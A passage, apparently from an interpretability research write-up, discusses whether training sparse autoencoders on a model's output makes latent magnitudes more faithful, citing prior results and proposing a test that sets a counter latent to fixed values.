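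There is little evidence about which effect dominates. Quirke and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the output barely changed how well continuous latents detect concepts, except for a small gain at layer 18, but their scores don't measure whether the magnitudes are accurate. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports training some SAEs with a causal loss and testing latents, including one that acts as a counter in an artificial language, by setting them to fixed values. Setting such a counter to a series of values and checking whether the model's predictions follow the count would test its magnitude directly. Comparing the results for an ordinary SAE and one trained on the output would show whether the training objective makes the magnitudes more faithful to the model.
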